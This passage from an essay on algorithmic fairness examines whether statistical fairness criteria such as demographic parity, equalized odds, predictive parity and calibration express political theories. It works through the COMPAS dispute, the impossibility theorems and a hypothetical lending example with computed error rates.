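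There is a better defence of using group averages. Nobody can tell from one refusal whether Paul, the applicant from B, was unlucky, so a luck egalitarian who insisted on knowing could never assess a lender. Across hundreds of applicants, chance events in individual lives matter less, and a persistent gap between groups is evidence of something systematic. Such a gap may show that circumstances are affecting people's prospects, but its absence does not show that they aren't, because disadvantages unconnected with group membership do not create a gap between the averages.

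### Equal standing instead of equal shares

Relational egalitarians have a different objection, which would still apply if a criterion took account of whole lives. They think equality is about how people stand towards one another, and that people's shares of goods matter mainly because they affect these relations. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, traces the debate to Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?* and introduces it for people who build robots.

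Anderson's dispute with Cohen about a gardener shows how far apart the two kinds of egalitarian can be. Sue has the talent to be a doctor, but if both jobs paid the same average wage, she would rather garden. Cohen thought that an egalitarian outlook should move her to choose medicine, because this would do more for the worst-off. He suggested that she creates an inequality by gardening, since she enjoys her work more than they enjoy theirs. Anderson answers that Sue earns no more than anyone else and so has no inequality to justify. In a passage that Cerbone quotes, Anderson concludes that "justice is fundamentally a virtue of agents, not a distributive pattern".

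If she is right, no equation between rates can define justice, because such an equation is a distributive pattern. Cerbone discusses a case from Cynthia Dwork that helps show why someone might believe this. One interviewer picks a letter of the alphabet at random and rejects every applicant whose name begins with it. Another rejects every applicant whose name begins with A, out of dislike for such names. If the first interviewer draws an A, the two reject the same people, and every criterion based on decisions, outcomes and groups gives the same result for both. Yet the rejected applicants might reasonably resent the second interviewer more.

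The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination can be wrong because it compounds an earlier wrong. Cerbone thinks she would say that neither interviewer discriminated, presumably because nobody has oppressed people whose names begin with A. Her verdict would change if the rejected names were common in a group that employers had shut out for generations, even with the same number of rejections.

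The lending example has the same gap. Suppose that B's low scorers have few savings because employers once refused to hire their parents. By relying on those savings, the bank makes the earlier wrong harm the family again. If the cause was instead a run of bad harvests, there is no earlier wrong to compound. The table of scores and repayments could be identical in the two cases.

A defender of the criteria can answer that rates still matter to a relational egalitarian because unequal rates can cause unequal standing or be evidence of it. If banks refuse one group year after year, its members may end up renting from the other group and working in its shops, which is clearly an inequality of standing. This gives some support to demographic parity, since that kind of dependence depends on who has credit, regardless of who would have repaid. But the strength of the support varies with the society.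 A gap in approval rates between two secure and respected groups might have no such effect, and equal rates would do little for a group whose members the bank approves on humiliating terms.

### What lay people choose

If the mappings described how people think, political outlook should help predict which criterion a person prefers. Experiments with members of the public provide only indirect evidence on this, and the criterion participants favour varies between experiments.

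In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked people online how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 90% and 10%, the proportional rule would give $45,000 and $5,000. Participants tended to prefer this rule, which the researchers call "calibrated fairness", though it differs from calibration within groups. A second experiment also told participants the applicants' race, and its results gave some support to affirmative action.

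In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause instead showed people the predictions of two algorithms at a time and asked which discriminated more. They chose each new pair based on the participant's previous answers, to find the criterion that best fitted that participant. Demographic parity was the best match in both of their settings, criminal risk and skin cancer risk, and remained so when they explained the alternatives.

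The two results are compatible, because one experiment was about dividing money between two people and the other was about comparing groups. Neither result is much evidence about political theory. A participant may divide a loan in proportion to repayment rates because reliable people deserve more, or as a compromise between equality and getting the money back. Demographic parity may also do well partly because unequal numbers of favourable predictions are easy to spot, while noticing unequal error rates takes some arithmetic.

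Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that people's political views did influence which features they thought it fair to use in bail decisions. This fits Calsamiglia's remark that the main disagreement is about which characteristics are irrelevant. But the finding is weaker evidence for the mappings between criteria and theories than a link between politics and choice of criterion would be, since two people who agree that a defendant's family history is irrelevant may still disagree about whether to equalise error rates. A direct test would require asking the same people about their politics, their preferred criterion and their reasons, since people can support the same criterion on different grounds.

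## Whether the impossibility theorems force a political choice

If each fairness criterion expressed a political theory, a proof that the criteria conflict would seem to show that designers of algorithms must choose between political theories. Some researchers have read the "impossibility theorems" of 2016 and 2017 roughly this way. The theorems arose from a public dispute about COMPAS.

### The COMPAS dispute

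COMPAS, made by Northpointe, gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Many American states and localities use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It does not take a defendant's race into account. In 2016 the news website ProPublica analysed scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people.

ProPublica counted any score above 4 as high risk. That cutoff produced the false positive rates that Long discusses, 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, black defendants were only about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk label. ProPublica acknowledged, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the tool made mistakes about equally often for both groups, but it objected that the kinds of mistakes differed.

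Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, since a high-risk label was about equally reliable for black and white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova checked these claims on the records of 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. She found that the scores were roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher, but that the error rates were unequal, as ProPublica had reported. Some critics thought a cutoff of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but a large imbalance in error rates remained at 7.

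She also calculated how the imbalance could affect sentences. If every high-risk label adds the same amount to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve longer on average, by that amount multiplied by the gap between the two groups' rates. If each label added 12 months, the Broward County figures imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants.

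### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova explained the conflict with an equation that links the error rates to the base rate. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of positive predictions that are correct, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. A group of N people then contains:

true positives = N × p × TPR

false positives = N × (1 − p) × FPR

Dividing the second line by the first gives the number of false positives for every true positive. This number must also equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, because every positive prediction is either true or false. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives:

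FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first factor is the odds that a member of the group has the predicted trait, and no model can change it. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

The bank in the lending example already satisfies predictive parity, with 80% of borrowers repaying in each group. If it equalises the true positive rates at 66.7% by refusing 25 of A's high scorers, the equation gives these false positive rates:

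Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.667 = 16.7%

Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.667 = 11.1%

The counts confirm these false positive rates, since the bank lends to 25 of A's 150 defaulters (about 17%) and 20 of B's 180 (about 11%). The bank could equalize the rates by refusing still more of A's high scorers, but it would then approve a smaller share of repayers in A than in B.

In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal positive predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, because the tool flagged a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who reoffended.

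The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the PPV is 1 in both groups, because nobody is then a false positive. Chouldechova does not discuss this case. It does not require a perfect model. A bank that lent to half of the repayers in each group and to no defaulters would satisfy both equalized odds and her version of predictive parity, which covers only positive predictions. But 67% of the people it refused in A would have defaulted, compared with 75% in B. If predictive parity must also hold for negative predictions, the only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

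### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Their version of equalized odds consists of two "balance" conditions, one for people who turn out positive and one for people who turn out negative. They showed that scores can meet both conditions and be calibrated within groups only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction.

A short calculation shows why. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the group's positives and y the average score of its negatives. Then:

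p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

In group A, for example, repayers average 0.68 and defaulters 0.32, and half of the group repays, so the average is 0.5. Rearranging the equation gives:

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so the right-hand side is also the same and the base rates must be equal. The exception is when x is 1, because we cannot divide by 1 − x. The first equation then makes y equal to 0, so prediction is perfect, with every positive scored 1 and every negative scored 0.

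The theorem applies to any method of producing scores, so a judge who estimated each defendant's risk by intuition would face the same conflict as COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside the two special cases, people can always criticise a set of risk scores as biased on some natural ground. They do not recommend which condition to give up or claim that all such criticisms are equally good.

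### Why demographic parity conflicts with both

Demographic parity has its own conflicts with the other criteria, and better prediction does not resolve them. Under equalized odds, as in Yeom and Tschantz's argument, the groups' lending rates differ by:

(TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B)

When base rates differ, the difference in approval rates between groups is zero only if TPR equals FPR, meaning repayers are no more likely than defaulters to get a loan. The difference is largest with a perfect predictor, when it equals the gap in base rates.

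For predictive parity, let r be the lending rate and m the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Every repayer is either approved or refused, so:

p = r × PPV + (1 − r) × m

Predictive parity requires both groups to have the same PPV (the share of people predicted positive who turn out positive) and the same m (the share of people predicted negative who turn out positive). If the share of people predicted positive, r, is also the same in both groups, then the base rate, p, must be too. So when base rates differ, predictive parity and equal rates of positive prediction can't both hold, even if prediction is perfect.

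The bank could still combine demographic parity with the positive half of predictive parity. If it lent to 100 high scorers in each group, 80% of its borrowers in each group would repay. But 35% of the people it refused in A would have repaid, compared with 20% in B.

### From conflicting rates to conflicting theories

The impossibility theorems show that the criteria cannot all hold when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. The argument for a forced political choice adds that each criterion expresses a political theory, so designers who adopt one criterion and give up another side with one theory against another, whether or not they realise it.

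Heidari and colleagues make a version of this argument about desert. They argue that equalized odds assumes people with the same outcome are equally deserving, whereas predictive parity assumes this of people with the same prediction. They interpret the theorems as contradictions between criteria with irreconcilable moral assumptions. In the lending example, the two assumptions conflict for 120 of the 600 applicants, namely the 70 repayers whom the bank refuses and the 50 borrowers who default.

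But this disagreement about desert does not explain the mathematical conflict, because it arises whenever the model makes a mistake, whereas the mathematical conflict depends on the base rates. Suppose B had the same numbers of high and low scorers as A, and they repaid at the same rates as A's. The bank would then satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. It would still refuse 60 people who would have repaid, and the two assumptions would still imply different answers about whether those people deserved loans.

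Heidari and colleagues also think that usually at most one of the assumptions is morally acceptable in a given setting, so satisfying both criteria is often unnecessary. This is right if the only reason to care about a criterion is its assumption about desert, but a bank may have other reasons. Its loan officers need predictions that are equally reliable for both groups, and people in B who would repay but are refused a loan may reasonably ask why the bank refuses repayers in B more often than repayers in A.

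Arif Khan and colleagues interpret the conflict as one between rewarding people's existing qualifications and giving them opportunities to develop new ones. They place decisions on a spectrum between these aims. A king's race to find out whether anyone can outrun him is at the first end, because it only needs to be open to everybody. Bank loans are near that end too, since lending depends mainly on whether applicants can repay now. A television talent show is further along if its judges hold blind auditions but also favour singers who would gain from the coaching. University admissions are closer to the other end, partly because students share the cost of developing their abilities. The far end is a society where discrimination shuts some groups out of almost every desirable position, and competitions might serve purely to spread opportunities.

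The spectrum is a sensible guide to a decision's purpose, and it makes the conflict between criteria look less like a paradox, because people expect values to compete. But it does not fit the COMPAS dispute well, because neither side's criterion gives anyone a chance to develop skills. Equalized odds, which Arif Khan and colleagues list under Rawls's principle, allows a bank to lend only to people who would repay anyway. Demographic parity fits the second end of the spectrum better, because it can require a bank to lend to people who do not yet qualify.

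The same three researchers later changed their interpretation. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, assign calibration and predictive parity to formal equality of opportunity. They assign equalized odds to what the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus" equality, which requires that a test's errors not follow group lines. On this reading, Northpointe wanted COMPAS to judge people accurately on their past conduct, while ProPublica wanted it to estimate their future conduct accurately. The two aims conflict, they argue, when people have not had fair chances in life. (They also think that nobody should use a tool like COMPAS at all.)

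This is a much narrower disagreement, since both sides now want a fair contest and neither represents Rawls or luck egalitarianism. The contrast between past and future is also doubtful, because a calibrated score is an estimate of future conduct. Fishkin would give bonus points to members of a group that a test underestimates, which would improve calibration. Our bank's scores do not underestimate either group on average, so under his remedy it would add no points, even though its error rates are unequal.

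Unequal base rates don't always come from unfair chances. Old and young patients have different rates of many diseases, and the identity applies to a diagnostic test just as it does to COMPAS. Khan and colleagues use base rates only as a rough sign of people's life chances. Equal base rates can also hide unfair chances, since two groups may repay loans at the same rate because one of them made far greater sacrifices to do so.

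### Satisfying every criterion approximately

The theorems concern exact equality, which no regulator is likely to demand. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show analytically that slightly relaxing the requirements allows many models to satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria. They conclude that fairness on several measures at once is much easier to achieve than researchers had believed.

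The lending example illustrates how this can work. Suppose a regulator allows gaps of up to 5 percentage points. The bank could refuse 15 of A's high scorers and lend to 5 of B's low scorers:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 67.5% | 4.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0% | 13.3% | 4.7 |
| Borrowers who repay | 80.0% | 77.1% | 2.9 |
| Lending rate | 45.0% | 35.0% | 10.0 |

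This policy nearly satisfies both equalized odds and the positive half of predictive parity, but not demographic parity. Twelve of the 15 people who lose their loans in A would have repaid, and four of the five who gain loans in B default.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly anticipated this response. They proved that a set of scores can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, and that smaller permitted gaps require base rates closer to equal or prediction closer to perfect. Approximate compatibility therefore helps most when the groups' base rates are similar. The 10-point difference in the example is small enough for the 5-point tolerance. But if 80% of one group and 20% of another would repay, a bank with a PPV and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups would have false positive rates of 80% and 5%.

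Choosing a tolerance also requires a moral judgement. Among the 1,795 black defendants in Broward County who were not rearrested, five percentage points amounts to about 90 people. Someone who thinks only predictive parity matters has no reason to accept any extra refusals for the sake of the other criteria. Bell and colleagues' result therefore helps mainly people who care about several criteria and would accept a compromise. It weakens the claim that designers must sacrifice one criterion entirely, but they still have to decide how much of each to give up.

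Different criteria can also apply to different stages of a decision. Our bank could keep its calibrated scores, so that 0.8 still means an 80% chance of repayment in both groups, and then lend to the top half of each group. The scores would satisfy calibration and the loans would satisfy demographic parity. But the loans would no longer satisfy predictive parity, because 80% of borrowers in A would repay and only 60% of those in B. A luck egalitarian who wants equal lending rates can therefore agree with a meritocrat that the bank needs accurate scores, and disagree only about how the bank should use them.

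### One theory, several criteria or none

The second premise, that each criterion expresses a theory, is weaker than the first. Some matches between criteria and theories are open to doubt, and someone with a single theory can also want different criteria for different decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that COMPAS's higher false positive rate for black people seems unfair to them if a high score leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. The scores and error rates would be the same in both cases. Someone with one consistent view of justice could therefore insist on equal false positive rates for detention and care more about missed cases when allocating drug treatment.

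Many people think it fair for airport security to screen everyone's bags, which satisfies demographic parity, even though passengers differ in how likely they are to carry a forbidden item. The same people may want a court to detain only dangerous defendants, even if detention rates then differ between groups. They can hold both views without changing their politics, because a bag search is a minor burden that everyone can share, while detention is too severe a burden to impose on everyone for the sake of equality.

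Some theories require none of the conflicting equalities. A libertarian can let a private lender ignore all of them. The theorems cannot rule out maximin either, which requires the policy that leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible, because at least one available policy must do this. *Fairness vs Performance* includes such aims when it studies the trade-off between a decision-maker's interests and fairness. It shows that the best available combinations of the two depend on the population, the chosen measure of fairness and what the decisions are worth to each side, not on the technical method. A lender that adopts maximin may still have to give up profit, but it does not have to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions.

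A criterion need not be part of the definition of fairness. Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that, of these criteria, only calibration could be necessary for fairness. If so, the theorems never require a designer to be unfair. Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the criteria are evidence about fairness, rather than the necessary or sufficient conditions they are usually taken to be. On this view, a gap in false positive rates is a reason to investigate, as an unusual blood test is a reason to examine a patient. Unequal base rates tend to produce such gaps, so a gap does not prove unfairness, and an investigator would look for other causes, such as poorer data about one group.

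This approach removes the contradiction, since evidence can point in different directions. But the investigator still needs an account of what unfairness is. Two auditors might agree that B's repayers face more refusals because they have fewer savings, but disagree about whether that is unfair.

### Changing the base rates and the stakes

Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, describe the conflict as depending on two background conditions, imperfect prediction and unequal base rates. Designers usually treat unequal base rates as a given, but an egalitarian may think they are the main injustice and that society should change them.

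Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, develops this kind of response under the name "substantive algorithmic fairness". He argues that relational and structural harms lie behind the impossibility, and that a method confined to the algorithm cannot address them. He proposes using ideas about social equality to work out what reform a situation needs, and when a formal criterion or an algorithm should be part of it, rather than writing substantive equality into another formula. His main example is the reform of pretrial detention.

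Suppose a savings programme helped 50 of B's low scorers become high scorers, with the same 80% chance of repaying as other high scorers. Group B would then have 150 high scorers and 150 low scorers, like A. The bank could keep its present model and cutoff, which would still make mistakes, and satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once, so nobody would have to choose between them.

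A government can also attach milder consequences to the prediction, so that the conflict between the criteria, though just as large, matters less to the people affected. In Chouldechova's calculation, the average harm to defendants who would not reoffend depends on the length of the penalty as well as the gap in error rates. With the Broward County gap of 21.4 points, if a high-risk label adds 30 days of detention, black defendants who would not reoffend are detained an average of 6.4 days longer than their white counterparts. If the label added only 5 days, the difference would be 1.1 days.

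These reforms take time, but a judge has to decide today whether to release the defendant in front of her. If she detains nobody, she avoids the unequal errors but may expose other people to violence. Green's approach does not rule out using a formal criterion in the meantime, so for now she still has to choose between criteria. It also does not remove politics from the decision. A luck egalitarian may want the government to fund B's savings programme, a libertarian may object to the taxes, and a supporter of formal equality may regard the programme as admirable but not required by fairness. Green's response does show that the choice between criteria need not be the most important political choice, since a city could argue about error rates for years without examining its decision to detain so many people.

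### Beigang's matched applicants

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute need not conflict. He uses a technique called matching to modify equalized odds and predictive parity so that both can hold. An auditor using matching, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares members of the two groups who are alike in every respect except group membership.

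Suppose the credit score captures every relevant similarity between our applicants. The auditor can pair 100 high scorers in A with 100 in B, and 150 low scorers in A with 150 in B. If the matched people repay at the usual rates, the results are:

| Matched applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 44% | 44% |
| True positive rate | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 14.3% |
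| Borrowers who repay | 80% | 80% |

The bank now satisfies both criteria without changing any decisions. Matching has made the base rates equal, so the theorems no longer apply. The test could still reveal discrimination. If the bank had refused some of B's high scorers while approving A's, the true positive rates of the matched groups would differ.

The result depends on whom the auditor leaves out. The 50 unmatched people in A are all high scorers, and the 50 in B are all low scorers. They cause the difference in base rates between the groups, so a luck egalitarian would want to know why the rates differ before excluding them. The bank that scored people only by neighbourhood could also pass, because it would treat matched applicants from the same neighbourhood alike. Beigang's modification removes the conflict by assuming that the matched features can justify any difference in treatment,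 which brings both criteria close to formal equality of opportunity. People who reject that assumption will not think he has reconciled the criteria they cared about.

Some philosophers dispute whether the matching makes sense, because they think race and sex are partly made up of social positions and so shouldn't be treated as separate from income or education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann about an algorithm that favours mathematics graduates when it looks for programmers. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in a given society, an auditor who compares men and women with the same degree has already removed part of the difference between the sexes. On this view, matching A's and B's applicants by savings could remove part of what it means to belong to B.

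One can accept matching for some purposes without settling that dispute. If an auditor wants to know whether a loan officer treats people with the same finances differently, comparing such people is the right test. But the comparison does not show whether the bank should rely on their finances at all.

### The choice that remains

A designer can't avoid moral questions by promising to satisfy every criterion exactly, because the theorems rule that out. But the remaining choice is usually more specific than one between Rawls and Nozick. Our bank has to decide whether to refuse some of A's high scorers, lend to some of B's low scorers, or let more of B's repayers go without loans. People can agree on one of these policies despite holding different political theories, and those who share a theory may still choose different policies if they disagree about how much a default harms a borrower.

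Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that calling these results an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The two exceptions to the theorems support this view, because important political disagreements remain even when the fairness criteria can be satisfied together.

If the bank knew exactly who would repay, it could satisfy both sides' criteria from the COMPAS dispute by lending to those people and nobody else. A defender of formal equality would have no objection, but a luck egalitarian could still object that group B's lower repayment rate came from poverty its members did not choose.

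A political choice remains even when groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that, in that case, giving everyone the same score meets all three of their conditions. A bank could then allocate loans by lottery and satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but meritocrats and defenders of desert would both object.

In both cases the bank can pass all the tests that the theorems show are generally incompatible, but it must still decide what its loans are for and which differences between applicants should count. Unless the people affected have a say, whoever sets the cutoff makes that decision, and at a bank that person will often choose the most profitable policy.
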